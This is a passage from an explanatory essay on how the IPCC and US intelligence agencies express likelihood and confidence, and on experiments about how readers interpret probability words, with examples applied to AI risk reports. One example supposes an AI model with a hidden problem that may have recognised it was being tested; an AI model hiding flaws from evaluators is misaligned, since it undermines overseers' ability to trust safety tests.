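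The same sentence shows how doubts about evidence can change the likelihood word. Two studies had each estimated a range for the warming, with 5% of the statistical uncertainty below it and 5% above. The IPCC took the narrowest range, to one decimal place, that covered both. On its scale, a 90% range is "very likely", but it wrote "likely" because the studies did not capture every source of error. For instance, both used climate models to estimate the pattern of warming that greenhouse gases produce, and the errors in those patterns cannot be estimated perfectly.

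The IPCC did the same with projections of future warming. GreenFacts, a website that republishes scientific assessments, reprints the IPCC's 2013 table, which treats the models' 5–95% ranges as "likely" ranges to allow for doubts about the models. In the scenario with the highest emissions, the range for late this century is 2.6°C to 4.8°C. The models alone give a 5% chance of warming above 4.8°C. "Likely" allows up to a 34% chance of warming outside the range, so if the two sides are equal, doubt about the models can raise the chance of warming above 4.8°C to 17%.

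It is sensible to lower the stated likelihood of a range when the method behind it is in doubt, and doing so helps correct the idea that weaker evidence for a severe outcome makes the outcome less likely. But readers can't tell whether "likely" means, say, a 70% result from a method the authors trust fully or a 90% result from a method they trust less.

Dethier suggests a way to choose between the two scales. If authors are fairly sure that allowing for a missing source of error would weaken the support for a claim, they should lower the likelihood. If they don't know which way it would push the result, they should leave the likelihood alone and lower the confidence. An AI evaluator could use the same rule. If a test sometimes misses a problem, a clean result is less reassuring, so the evaluator should raise the probability of the problem. If the tested version differs from the released one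 in ways that could make it safer or more dangerous, the evaluator should lower the confidence rating.

Dethier's main argument is about the probabilities themselves. Climate scientists use both Bayesian and classical statistics, and the IPCC reports results from both as "likely". A Bayesian 90% range has a 90% probability of containing the true value, given the data and a prior. A classical 90% range comes from a procedure whose ranges contain the true value in 90% of repeated uses, so the 90% describes the procedure rather than any single range.

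For its 2021 report, the IPCC combined Bayesian and classical estimates of how much warming people had caused by 2010–2019. A Bayesian study gave a range of 0.89°C to 1.17°C, a classical study gave 0.92°C to 1.30°C, and a third study gave 0.94°C to 1.22°C. From these, the IPCC arrived at a "likely" range of 0.8°C to 1.3°C. Dethier concludes that the likelihood terms have no single meaning as probabilities, but show how well a claim fits the evidence, as scored from 0 to 1 by whichever method the report's authors judged best.

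In some 2013 findings, the IPCC used "very likely" to mean that a statistical test had rejected the opposite claim at the 10% level. That is, if the opposite claim were true, data at least as extreme as those observed would turn up no more than 10% of the time. The test described earlier wrongly flags 10% of sound AI models, in a group where only 1% have a hidden problem. When it flags a model, it rejects the claim that the model is sound at the 10% level. By the IPCC's convention, the model then "very likely" has the problem, although the actual probability is about 8%.

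Climate findings are rarely so misleading, because physics gives strong independent reasons to expect greenhouse gases to warm the planet. The risk of being misled is greater for claims that were improbable to begin with, as many claims about AI catastrophes are. Dethier advises extreme care when using IPCC likelihoods in formal decision calculations.

### How authors use the scales

Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, surveyed scientists who were working on IPCC reports in 2018. They asked which confidence level the scientists would assign to each of seven combinations of evidence and agreement. Respondents could skip questions, and of the 346 people who opened the survey, between 210 and 247 answered each question about confidence levels.

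Their answers broadly followed the guidance. Confidence rose with both evidence and agreement, and somewhat more with evidence. But when both were low, only 12% declined to give a confidence level, although Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors not to give one in that case. Familiarity with the guidance may be part of the reason. Of the physical scientists, 81% said they followed it always or very frequently, compared with 53% of the social scientists, though only 16 physical scientists answered.

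Kause and colleagues then asked what range of probabilities the experts would attach to "likely" and "very unlikely" when each came with high or medium confidence. They counted an answer as accurate if it fell inside the IPCC's range.

| Phrase | IPCC range | Accurate answers |
|---|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 66–100% | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 66–100% | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 0–10% | 42% |
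| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 0–10% | 20% |

When a statement was rated medium confidence, the experts gave wider ranges and moved both ends towards 50%. They were treating the evidence rating as information about the probability. By the IPCC's definitions this is a mistake, because a likelihood term has the same range whatever the confidence. The mistake is understandable, since someone who learns that the basis for "very unlikely" is only moderate has a reason to wonder whether the true probability is above 10%. A hospital manager reading a statement about an AI model is unlikely to keep the two scales separate if people who write these reports can't.

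In the three special reports that the IPCC published in 2018 and 2019, the ratings that reached governments were mostly ratings of confidence. Confidence terms made up 79% of the uncertainty terms in the summary for policymakers on 1.5°C of warming, 94% in the one on land, and 98.5% in the one on the ocean and frozen regions. Ratings of evidence and agreement were common in the chapters but made up 1.5% or less of the terms in each summary. The use of likelihood terms depended heavily on who was writing. In the report on 1.5°C, 71% of them appeared in a single chapter, which had 42% of the report's authors who had a background in the physical science group.

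Low ratings also nearly disappeared between the chapters and the summaries. In interviews, authors said that space was short and that governments would ask why they were being told things in which the authors had low confidence. Leaving out such findings is reasonable in most cases, but it can remove a severe risk with thin evidence from the only pages a minister reads. The guidance allows authors to report low confidence on matters of major concern, and the interviewees said they could include such findings if they defended them strongly.

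The 14 interviewees, 12 of whom wrote for the land and ocean reports, also disagreed about what the scales measure. Most thought likelihood came from a model or statistical analysis, and confidence was their own judgement of the finding. One treated "very confident" and "very likely" as nearly the same. A team projecting the loss of glaciers could have turned its numbers into likelihoods, but it chose "medium confidence" because its models were simple. One of its authors admitted that the team had not done this consistently. Only two of the 14 had worked on a physical science report, where likelihood terms are most common, so the interviews are weak evidence of how that group thinks.

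*Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments* (Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2019) counted 1,979 confidence terms and 1,212 likelihood terms in the physical science volume of the 2013 report. In the summary for policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were medium or lower, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely". The highest categories made up at most 8% in any part the paper compared. It concluded that the IPCC's tone is remarkably conservative, given how strongly scientists agree that people are changing the climate.

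The count is useful, but Herrando-Pérez and colleagues ranked the likelihood terms from 1 to 6 and mistakenly described the ranks as strength of evidence. If a coin had landed heads in half of a million throws, the statement that it will land heads next would get the lowest rank, "about as likely as not", even though the evidence for that probability would be very strong.

The count also leaves out the IPCC's firmest conclusions, because authors can state a finding as fact, with no rating, when the evidence is overwhelming. The 2013 summary states without any qualifier that the combined effect of people and nature on the planet's energy balance is positive. It then rates the ten separate causes, six of them at low or medium confidence. Counting terms makes this look like uncertainty about warming, but much of it is about the details. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues propose a top category for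 established facts, which would help keep readers from mistaking a missing rating for a weak one.

### Whether to keep the system

The best argument for keeping two scales is that one scale can't express both a result and how far to trust it. Dethier points out that every statistical study of the climate relies on simplifications, some of them known to be false, so an accurate summary has to include both. The IPCC could manage with one scale by giving up numbers or by replacing the published results with its experts' own probabilities. Giving up numbers would discard useful information. Using the experts' probabilities would give readers something closer to a true probability, but it would change the IPCC's job from summarising research to interpreting it.

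There are also practical reasons to keep the system. A fixed scale makes authors decide what they mean by "likely", and the traceable account lets outsiders check how they reached a rating. Nearly all the interviewed authors thought the system worked reasonably well and mainly wanted clearer instructions. Changing it also causes problems, as the 2010 change showed.

Some of the people who wrote the 2010 guidance would replace the IPCC's confidence scale with five descriptions of scientific understanding: limited, emerging, medium, divergent and robust. "Divergent" would be valuable for AI because it distinguishes conflicting test results from missing ones. Some philosophers would have authors give several probability ranges, with higher confidence in the wider ones. Smaller changes would also remove much of the confusion. Authors could print the confidence level every time, put the numbers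 beside the likelihood words, and note when doubts about a method had changed their choice of word.

For rare and severe outcomes, the weakest part of the IPCC's method is its rule against giving a likelihood when confidence is low. The IPCC's *Summary for Policymakers* calls the sudden loss of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet "possible" but gives no probability, because the evidence was insufficient. That describes the evidence accurately, but a coastal planner still has to decide how high to build. An AI company that followed the same rule could leave out the probability of every catastrophe it had not studied.

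The IPCC kept the 2010 guidance unchanged for its sixth report, partly so that readers could compare that report with the fifth, and reprinted the steps there. The seventh report is under way, and the IPCC (2026) scheduled the first expert review of its physical science volume for 10 August to 2 October 2026. It is unclear whether its authors are working from revised guidance. Readers should check the seventh report's definitions before comparing its ratings with older ones, because the IPCC has previously changed the meaning of "high confidence" while keeping the term.

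## Keeping likelihood and confidence in separate sentences: the rule in US intelligence

American intelligence analysts also rate how likely something is and how good their basis is for that judgment, but they are not allowed to put the two ratings in one sentence. The rule is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the other US intelligence agencies.

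### What analysts must write

Analysts describe how likely an event is using one of seven terms, each with a fixed probability range. There are two sets of these terms, and ODNI strongly discourages mixing the sets in one report.

| Probability | Term | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | Almost no chance | Remote |
| 5–20% | Very unlikely | Highly improbable |
| 20–45% | Unlikely | Improbable |
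| 45–55% | Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | Likely | Probable |
| 80–95% | Very likely | Highly probable |
| 95–99% | Almost certain | Nearly certain |

These ranges meet but don't overlap, so a given probability normally has only one term. They also differ from the IPCC's, where "very unlikely" means 0–10% instead of 5–20%. In the earlier example of an AI model with a possible hidden problem, doubt about the test raised the probability from 1.1% to 5.8%. An IPCC author could call both figures "very unlikely", but an American analyst would have to change "almost no chance" to "very unlikely", so a reader would notice the doubt.

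The scale has no term for anything below 1%. An analyst who called a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe "remote" would imply a probability at least ten times too high.

In the directive, confidence means the analyst's confidence in the basis for a judgement. It may rest on the logic and evidence behind the judgement, including the quantity and quality of the source material, and on how well the analyst understands the topic. ODNI also expects analysts to explain what causes their uncertainty, how far a judgement depends on assumptions and, where appropriate, what new information would change it. The directive doesn't define "high", "moderate" or "low" confidence.

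An AI company that followed the directive could write: "There is almost no chance that the model has the hidden problem. We have low confidence in this judgement, because the model may have recognised the test."

### Why the IPCC combines the ratings

An IPCC author could put the same information in one sentence, with the confidence level in brackets at the end. IPCC authors normally add a likelihood only once their confidence is high, so it makes sense to report the two together. This also saves space in a summary.

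ODNI says it keeps likelihood and confidence in separate sentences "to avoid confusion". Likelihood refers to an event, such as an invasion, whereas confidence refers to the analyst's grounds for the judgement. A reader can easily take "We have low confidence that an invasion is likely" as a single vague statement that an invasion probably won't happen.

American analysts can also give a likelihood when their confidence is low. ODNI tells them not to avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. That makes sense when officials have to decide soon. The IPCC summarises research, so it can report that the research doesn't support a number. For rare and severe outcomes the American rule seems better, because officials at least get an estimate with a warning about its basis.

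### How the rule came about

Sherman Kent, a senior CIA analyst, published a scale in 1964 that tied words such as "probable" to ranges of probability. The scale had no term for confidence. *Tackling Today's Intelligence Challenges* (Marchio, 2026) reports that analysts in the 1950s and 1960s who stated a confidence level usually meant a margin of error around an estimated number, such as Soviet industrial output. Marchio is a historian and former ODNI evaluator who led the rewriting of the directive in 2014.

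In January 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried giving judgements two ratings, a percentage for how probable the judgement was and a letter from A to C for the analysts' confidence in the source material. The agency asked 750 readers for their views, and 128 replied. Most of them liked the percentages, but few were enthusiastic about the letters. That July the agency dropped the letters, but it kept using the percentages until at least August 1977. With so few replies, the survey is a weak guide to what most readers wanted, but it does suggest that an evidence rating can seem useless to readers who don't know how to use it.

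The rating became important after October 2002, when a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment by the intelligence agencies, judged with "high confidence" that Iraq was continuing its chemical, biological, nuclear and missile programmes. The United States invaded in 2003, and the search for the weapons found none. Friedman and Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), point out that "high confidence" could have meant that the claim was about 90% likely to be true, or that it was about 60% likely and most analysts agreed it was probably correct. There was little discussion at the time of which it meant.

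Mark Lowenthal, a senior intelligence official when the estimate appeared, realised afterwards that policymakers might not understand such terms and asked a colleague to write an explanation. From 2005 the National Intelligence Council, which produces the joint estimates, printed a version of it in them:

- High confidence generally means that the information is of high quality, or that the nature of the issue allows a solid judgement.
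- Moderate confidence means that the information is plausible and comes from credible sources, but isn't good enough or corroborated enough for a higher rating.
- Low confidence means that the information is questionable, fragmentary or poorly corroborated, or that analysts have serious concerns about the sources.

The council also defined two terms that are common in writing about AI risk. "Might" meant that analysts could not assess the likelihood, usually because information was missing or sketchy. "We cannot rule out" meant that an event was unlikely but would have consequences serious enough to mention. AI companies use both terms, and the same distinction would help readers tell whether a company had estimated a probability.

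Congress had meanwhile passed the Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004. *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, by Marcoci, Vercammen and Burgman, quotes the act's question of whether analysts "properly caveat and express uncertainties or confidence" in their judgements. The "or" left it unclear whether uncertainty and confidence were two things or one. In 2007 ODNI wrote the first version of the directive to carry out the act. It told analysts to state and explain their level of confidence, but did not define confidence.

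Agencies filled the gap in different ways, according to a paper by researchers at the National Intelligence University that ODNI (2024) released under freedom of information law. All the agencies put most weight on the quality of sources. Some also considered the assumptions behind a judgement, the difficulty of the question or the chance that somebody was deceiving them. Two agencies could therefore rate the same evidence differently.

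Senior readers complained that the resulting statements were confusing, especially when likelihood and confidence appeared in one sentence. In 2013 Robert Cardillo, a deputy director of national intelligence, told the National Intelligence Council and contributors to the President's Daily Brief to state likelihood and confidence separately. Other offices could still choose whether to use confidence levels. The 2015 revision of the directive barred every agency from combining the two in one sentence.

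### Britain's yardstick

The Iraq war also led to calls for clearer wording in Britain. Marcoci and colleagues report that the Chilcot inquiry into Britain's part in the war recommended that analysts state explicitly how likely events are and, separately, how robust the evidence is.

British analysts use a scale called the probability yardstick. Like the American scale, it ties set phrases to ranges of percentages. It covers only likelihood, which meets the first half of the recommendation, but analysts have to describe the evidence separately to meet the second half. The phrases and ranges aren't identical to the American ones, so anyone borrowing a word such as "likely" should print its range. Dhami (2018) notes that agencies rely on one another's earlier reports, so a misunderstood phrase can lead to further errors in later ones. The same could happen when one AI company quotes another's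 risk report.

### The university's critique

The university's paper, which uses information up to April 2019, argues that separating the sentences did not remove the confusion. Its main objection is that the same factors determine both ratings. An analyst who receives a new report from a good source will probably change both the probability of an invasion and their confidence in it, so readers can't easily tell what the confidence rating adds.

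The two ratings can move in different directions even though they share their inputs. Suppose an analyst thinks an invasion is 80% likely because of one rumour, and then five reliable reports arrive, three pointing to an invasion and two against it. The probability may fall towards 50% while confidence rises. In the earlier example, a thousand throws of a bent coin provided very strong evidence, but the forecast was still uncertain.

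The complaint that most analysts seem to default to "moderate" is harder to answer. If nearly every judgement gets the same rating, the rating can't help an official decide which judgements to question. This default is likely wherever writers lack agreed criteria and could face criticism for choosing either extreme, and it could easily develop in AI companies' reports too.

The paper also gives two invented forecasts. In one, Sylvania will "probably" invade Freedonia tomorrow, and the analysts have moderate confidence in that judgement. In the other, Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade, and the analysts have low confidence. The university's researchers call the first plausible and the second nonsensical.

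### Can an analyst be almost certain with low confidence?

Whether the second forecast makes sense depends on what "confidence" means. Friedman and Zeckhauser distinguish three meanings: how reliable the available evidence is, how far reasonable people could disagree about the probability, and how much the probability could change with more information.

The university's researchers are nearly right if confidence describes how much careful analysts could disagree. Suppose the 97% is an average of the figures those analysts could defend, weighted by how credible each one is. If a share *w* of the weight is on figures of 50% or below, the average can be at most 1 − 0.5*w*, even if all the other figures are 100%. For an average of 97%, *w* can be no more than 6%. For an average of 60%, it could be as high as 80%. Someone who is nearly certain can therefore give little weight to much lower figures.

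The same limit applies to new information. An analyst's probability today should equal the average of the probabilities they expect to hold after learning more. If they expect it to fall on average, they should lower it now. An analyst at 97% should therefore see at most a 6% chance that new information will bring them to 50% or below.

But the forecast can make sense if confidence is about the reliability of the evidence. Friedman and Zeckhauser define reliability by how little a judgement depends on what the analyst believed before looking at the case. A doctor may tell a patient that she almost certainly doesn't have a rare disease, because so few people do. The doctor is very sure, and probably right, but has no evidence about this patient. If Sylvania had invaded Freedonia every spring for sixty years, an analyst with no spies there could still be almost certain of an invasion this spring.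 Under the National Intelligence Council's definition, that judgement could even deserve *high* confidence, because the nature of the issue makes a solid judgement possible.

Friedman and Zeckhauser describe a 2007 briefing in which the CIA's director, Michael Hayden, told President George W. Bush about a suspected nuclear reactor at al-Kibar in Syria. Hayden later recalled saying that the reactor was of course part of a weapons programme, but that he could give this judgement only with low confidence because he couldn't find the other parts, such as a plant to reprocess fuel. Bush said that his policy allowed a strike only against an imminent threat, and decided that a low-confidence judgement could not justify one. Israel destroyed the site later that year.

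The al-Kibar case shows that an official can receive "virtually certain" and "low confidence" together and make sensible use of both, though two details complicate the example. Friedman and Zeckhauser write that analysts had no reliable evidence that al-Kibar was a military facility, but later write that analysts had more reliable evidence about it than about the compound where Osama bin Laden was hiding. Bush also had time to wait, since analysts thought the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon.

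An AI company could likewise say that there is "almost no chance" of a catastrophe and that it has low confidence in this judgment. This would be coherent if the company had a good general reason to think such events are rare but little evidence about its own model. The company should then explain that general reason, because the whole estimate depends on it.

### The CIA on the origin of COVID-19

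On 25 January 2025 the CIA released its judgement on the origin of the COVID-19 pandemic. In a statement printed by CBS News, the agency assessed "with low confidence" that a research-related origin was "more likely than a natural origin", meaning spread from animals. It added that both remained plausible.

The CIA put confidence and likelihood in one sentence, which analysts aren't supposed to do under the directive. It may not have broken the rule, since a spokesperson's statement isn't necessarily an analytic report and "more likely than" isn't one of the seven terms. But the statement also didn't specify how likely the agency thought a research-related origin was. If the two origins are the only possibilities, "more likely" means anything above 50%, which on the directive's scale ranges from "roughly even chance" to "almost certain".

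News organisations turned the comparison into firmer statements:

- NBC News wrote that the CIA "has concluded that it's likely" that the virus leaked from a Chinese laboratory, as quoted in ASCP's *CIA Now Says SARS-CoV-2 Is More Likely To Have Been Leaked* (2025), a news summary from a pathologists' society.
- HealthDay's *CIA Now Backs Lab Leak Theory for COVID-19, but Confidence Remains Low* (2025) called a leak "the likely origin".
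- The Washington Times (2025) wrote that the virus "most likely originated" in a laboratory.
- The *Daily Mail* ran a headline that Covid "DID come from Chinese lab", which Science Feedback, a fact-checking site, judged a misrepresentation.

In an intelligence report, "likely" means 55–80%, so by using that word NBC and HealthDay ruled out figures just above 50% that the CIA had left open. Printing "DID" in a headline removes the uncertainty altogether. KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab* kept the comparison, and Fortune (2025) explained that low confidence suggests the evidence is deficient, inconclusive or contradictory.

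NBC, HealthDay and the *Washington Times* all reported the low confidence rating too. Most of the distortion was in the likelihood, which the CIA had expressed loosely. Following the directive fully would probably have helped, because a sentence such as "We judge that a research-related origin is likely (55–80%)", if that was the agency's view, leaves less to interpret. But separate sentences also make it easier for a headline writer to quote the likelihood and drop the confidence rating, and a company that publishes risk statements should expect this.

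The CIA also changed its position without new intelligence. For years it had said that it could not reach a conclusion. KSL reports that William Burns, the CIA's director until that month, had asked for a clear determination, and the agency's analysts re-examined the intelligence they already had. A shift in its estimate from 50% to 55% would be enough to produce the new statement, so readers would have been wrong to take "the CIA now says" to mean that the agency had found new evidence.

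### What confidence should tell a decision-maker

Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that officials need all three kinds of confidence, because each bears on a different question. The reliability of the evidence bears on whether an action is justified. In standard decision theory, a 60% chance counts the same however good the evidence for it, but many people think a government shouldn't harm anyone without concrete evidence, which is also why courts exclude hearsay.

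When analysts disagree, an official can ask why. Before the raid on bin Laden's compound in Pakistan, the head of the CIA team looking for him put the chance that he was there at 95%, and the agency's deputy director, Michael Morell, put it at 60%. When President Obama asked why their estimates differed, Morell explained that the mistake over Iraq's weapons had made him wary of circumstantial evidence.

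When to act depends partly on how much the estimate could still change. When analysts first told Obama about the compound in autumn 2010, he asked them to collect more information. By spring 2011 they had run out of practical ways to collect more, and each week of delay raised the chance that bin Laden would leave. The evidence was still circumstantial and the analysts still disagreed, but there was little to gain by waiting, and Obama ordered the raid.

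To see whether professionals use these distinctions, Friedman and Zeckhauser surveyed 223 people at the National War College, mostly mid-career American military officers and civilian security officials. Each read about a hostage rescue, a drone strike and a restriction on air travel after a reported terrorist plot. In the hostage scenario, analysts put the chance that the hostages were in a compound at either 60% or 75%. They had either little or a lot of reliable evidence, disagreed either a little or a lot, and either did or didn't expect further investigation to change their assessment. The researchers chose the versions at random. Respondents used a seven-point scale to rate their agreement with four statements about the proposed action.

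The probability and all three kinds of confidence affected the answers. Support for acting depended on the probability, the amount of disagreement and the prospect of new information. The effect of reliable evidence on support was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = 0.06).

As the researchers had predicted, the prospect of new information had its largest effect on whether respondents wanted to gather more before deciding. If the analysts' assessment could change, respondents wanted more information whether the analysts disagreed a lot (an average of 5.32 out of 7) or a little (5.19). If it was unlikely to change, disagreement mattered more, with averages of 5.01 and 4.31 respectively. Some respondents apparently wanted to delay even when analysts expected to learn little, which is hard to justify unless those respondents hoped the analysts would settle their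 differences by talking.

In a second experiment, 1,000 people recruited online, with no special expertise, made political forecasts and rated their confidence in each of the three ways on a five-point scale. They gave all three the same rating only 17% of the time. When forecasting whether Hillary Clinton would win the 2016 election, for example, they tended to think that they had plenty of reliable evidence and that more study wouldn't change their minds, but that reasonable people could disagree. A single label such as "moderate confidence" would have hidden that difference.

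These results are encouraging, but they don't show that officials make better decisions with the extra detail, and the scenarios were far simpler than real ones. The scenario text always gave the probability and the confidence in separate sentences, so the experiment can't show whether the directive's ban on combining them helps. The text also described the evidence in plain words instead of using "low" or "high" confidence, which may matter more than the sentence break. *Probability and confidence* (Duke, 2023) reports experiments in which readers misinterpreted confidence levels, and in one of them, explaining the source of the uncertainty helped.

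An AI company deciding whether to release a model could use the three descriptions. It might write: "We put the probability of the hidden problem at 5.8%. We have run only one kind of test. Our evaluators' estimates range from 1% to 20%, and a month of testing with a different method could change ours substantially." This gives a manager a reason to wait a month. "Low confidence" alone would not, because it would be equally true if no further test were possible.

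### Proposals for reform

The university's researchers set out four options for confidence levels: reinforce them, refine them, replace them or do nothing. To reinforce them, the agencies would agree on definitions and apply them everywhere, after a trial they were willing to see fail. The researchers suspect that better guidance wouldn't be enough, because the problem lies in the concept itself. Refining them would mean reworking how analysts get from evidence to a rating, for example with Friedman and Zeckhauser's three-way split. Replacing them would mean finding another way to convey uncertainty. The researchers asked readers to vote on the options in a survey.

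As of September 2025, according to Marchio, ODNI was considering a second revision of the directive, possibly with colours and shading to show uncertainty. *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, an essay by a former analyst in The Cipher Brief, proposes replacing the directive's seven likelihood bands with four. The analyst recalls working on thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage of which used the directive's scale. Analysts might well use a simpler scale more often, but the essay treats "unlikely" as anything below 30%. A word that covers both a 25% chance and a 1 in 1,000 chance is of little use to somebody judging the risk of a catastrophe.

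## Testing how readers understand the words

A scale of fixed words helps only if readers understand the words as the writer meant them. Psychologists have tested whether they do, for probability words and for evidence ratings. They found that an evidence rating can change how large readers think an effect is, and that a probability word can change how good readers think the evidence is. Some of these changes are mistakes, and others are reasonable.

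### How an evidence rating changes the judged effect

Schneider, Freeman and colleagues (2021), in *The effects of quality of evidence communication on perception of public health*, ran two randomised trials with American adults in autumn 2020. All participants saw an infographic that put the chance of COVID-19 infection or transmission at 16% without eye protection and 5.5% with it, but the researchers varied the label describing the evidence.

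In the first trial, 949 people saw an infographic that labelled the evidence either "low" or "high", then rated how effective they thought eye protection was from 1 to 7. The average was 4.64 in the "high" group and 4.16 in the "low" group, a difference of 0.27 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person from the "high" group would give a higher rating than one from the "low" group about 58% of the time, counting ties as half. The label had a larger effect on how far people trusted the information (0.39 standard deviations). Whether the infographic said "quality of evidence" or "certainty of evidence" made no difference to these ratings.

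The second trial, with 1,191 people, added a group who saw no label. The "low" group again rated eye protection as less effective than the "high" group did (4.11 against 4.65). The no-label group averaged 4.45, significantly higher than the "low" group and not significantly lower than the "high" group. Schneider and colleagues conclude that people treat unlabelled information as if the evidence for it were good. If readers of AI risk reports do the same, a company that writes "the risk is very low" without saying that the evidence is weak will make its claim sound better supported than it is.

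These readers weren't necessarily making a mistake. The researchers asked how effective people *thought* eye protection was, and someone who doubted it beforehand should change their mind less if the figures come from weak studies. Readers would be mistaken if they thought the infographic itself gave a smaller effect, but the researchers didn't report whether they did. The study also tested only one protective measure, with a one-word rating of the evidence and no reasons for that rating, so its results may not carry over to statements about harm.

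The IPCC authors surveyed by Kause and colleagues made a clearer mistake when they moved their probability estimates towards 50% for findings rated "medium confidence". If ordinary readers do the same, a weak evidence rating will make a "likely" harm seem less probable and a "very unlikely" one seem more probable.

### How a probability word changes the judged evidence

"Unlikely" and "a small probability" can describe the same chance, but "unlikely" draws attention to the event not happening. Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues (2025) tested this difference in eight experiments with 4,150 people in total, reported in *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science*. They registered their plans before collecting the data, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

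In one experiment, 481 British residents read forecasts that used either "unlikely" or "there is a small possibility". On average they took "unlikely" to mean a slightly higher probability, 24% compared with 19%. Yet when asked to explain an "unlikely" flood, 97% chose a reason why it would not happen, compared with 20% for "a small possibility". And 48% thought that a scientist who called a temperature rise "unlikely" disagreed with other scientists, compared with 22% for the other phrase.

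The researchers also showed people a graph of how many climate models projected each amount of sea-level rise, and asked which amount was "unlikely". Three in five picked an amount that no model had projected, compared with one in ten when the phrase was "a small possibility". Someone who reads that a catastrophe is "unlikely" might similarly think that no evidence points to one.

In another experiment, 414 people read invented newspaper headlines, then judged how many of 100 climate scientists would agree with a forecast and how solid the evidence for it was. Using "unlikely" in a forecast of warming in Australia lowered perceived agreement by 1.17 standard deviations and perceived evidence by 0.77, much larger effects than in the eye-protection trials. In a forecast of less rain in Africa, the word lowered perceived agreement by only 0.21 and had no significant effect on the evidence ratings.

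A further experiment presented 802 people with one of four statements about global warming of 3°C, all attributed to the IPCC.

| Wording | Scientists out of 100 thought to agree | Readers who focused on the event happening |
|---|---|---|
| It is unlikely that warming will reach 3°C | 42 | 34% |
| There is a small probability that it will | 59 | 75% |
| There is a 10–33% probability that it will | 62 | 79% |
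| It is likely that it will not | 40 | 39% |

The numerical range worked about as well as "a small probability", but reversing the sentence to use "likely" didn't help. The wording didn't significantly affect how concerned people were.

The effect on perceived evidence depends on what readers already believe. In an experiment with 873 people, "unlikely" lowered perceived agreement and evidence for a modest temperature rise, which many participants expected. It had no significant effect on either for a larger rise. Someone who expects an event and hears a scientist call it "unlikely" may reasonably suspect that the scientist is in a minority. The experiments were all about climate, so it isn't known how strongly "unlikely" affects readers of statements about AI, where expectations vary widely.

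Juanchich and colleagues recommend "a small probability" for events that the evidence supports as real possibilities. They cite an earlier study in which players of a computer game were less willing to evacuate when a landslide was described as "unlikely" than when it was described as having "a small probability". Their advice is good for severe risks, which officials should prepare for even if they probably won't happen. The researchers accept that "unlikely" is useful for telling readers that a claim lacks support and can be set aside. A writer who calls a severe risk "unlikely" only because it is improbable may accidentally give that impression.

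### What readers take the IPCC's words to mean

The largest test of probability words used sentences from IPCC reports. *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports* (Budescu, 2016) summarises the study, which collected almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples of the public in 17 languages. Participants read eight sentences and gave the probability they thought each expressed. One group saw the sentences as printed, along with the IPCC's table of definitions. The other saw sentences with the range written into them, as in "very likely (greater than 90%)".

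| Term | IPCC range | Answers that fitted, words and separate table | Answers that fitted, range in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people gave probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. According to a summary by Fordham University, where Budescu works, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70%. Putting the range in the sentence roughly doubled the share of answers that fit it for the two most extreme terms, but about two-thirds of readers still gave a number outside the printed range. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language*, a news item on the study, reports one researcher's explanation that people's opinions influenced their reading. Some participants may have answered with their own estimate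 of the probability, as people did in the eye-protection trials.

N. H. Ravindranath, who had helped to draft an IPCC summary, dismissed the problem at the time. In a SciDev.Net article by Verma, Howgego and Padma, he said that policymakers from 195 countries had understood the terms and that none had "raised any serious objection". But someone who takes "very likely" to mean 70% has no reason to object, because they don't know they have misunderstood.

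*Lost in translation?* compared readers in Britain and China and found that Chinese readers' interpretations were much further from the IPCC's definitions and varied more. An AI company that translates its risk report therefore can't assume that readers will understand a dictionary equivalent of "unlikely" in the same way.

Other experiments support printing numbers. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) gave 1,202 people probabilities as words, numbers or both. Readers given numbers, with or without words, agreed more closely with the intended meaning and distinguished better between low and high probabilities. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) tested four formats with 924 people, using the American intelligence scale. Readers' interpretations of negative terms such as "unlikely" matched the official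 ranges less well than their interpretations of positive ones.

Another remedy is to change the definitions to match how readers understand the terms. Budescu and three colleagues set new ranges for the four terms based on the American sample's everyday understanding, then applied them to the British and Australian answers. About 40% of answers fitted the new ranges, compared with 26% for the IPCC's, a gain as large as the one from printing the numbers. But ordinary readers use "very unlikely" for probabilities well above 10%, so a scale based on their usage would make the term even less useful for distinguishing a 1 in 10 chance from a 1 in 10,000 chance.

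Words for very small probabilities cause the largest errors. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health*, a review of 24 studies in which people put numbers on such words, found that they took "rare" to mean 10% on average. European medicine leaflets use "rare" for side effects that affect fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients, so the typical reader may overestimate the risk a hundredfold. If an AI harm has a probability of 1 in 10,000, a writer should print that number, since no common word will convey it.

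### The same word on two scales

Even a reader who has learned one scale can misread a statement that uses another. The American intelligence agencies and the IPCC define several of the same terms differently.

| Term | IPCC | US intelligence | Probabilities that fit both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 5–20% | 5–10% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 20–45% | 20–33% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 55–80% | 66–80% |
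| Very likely | 90–100% | 80–95% | 90–95% |

An intelligence analyst would call a 40% chance "unlikely", while an IPCC author would call it "about as likely as not". A 3% chance can be "unlikely" in an IPCC report, but it is "almost no chance" in an intelligence report. In an IPCC report, "likely" sets a minimum of 66%, which suits a writer who can defend a minimum but not a narrow range. In an intelligence report, it also sets a maximum of 80%.

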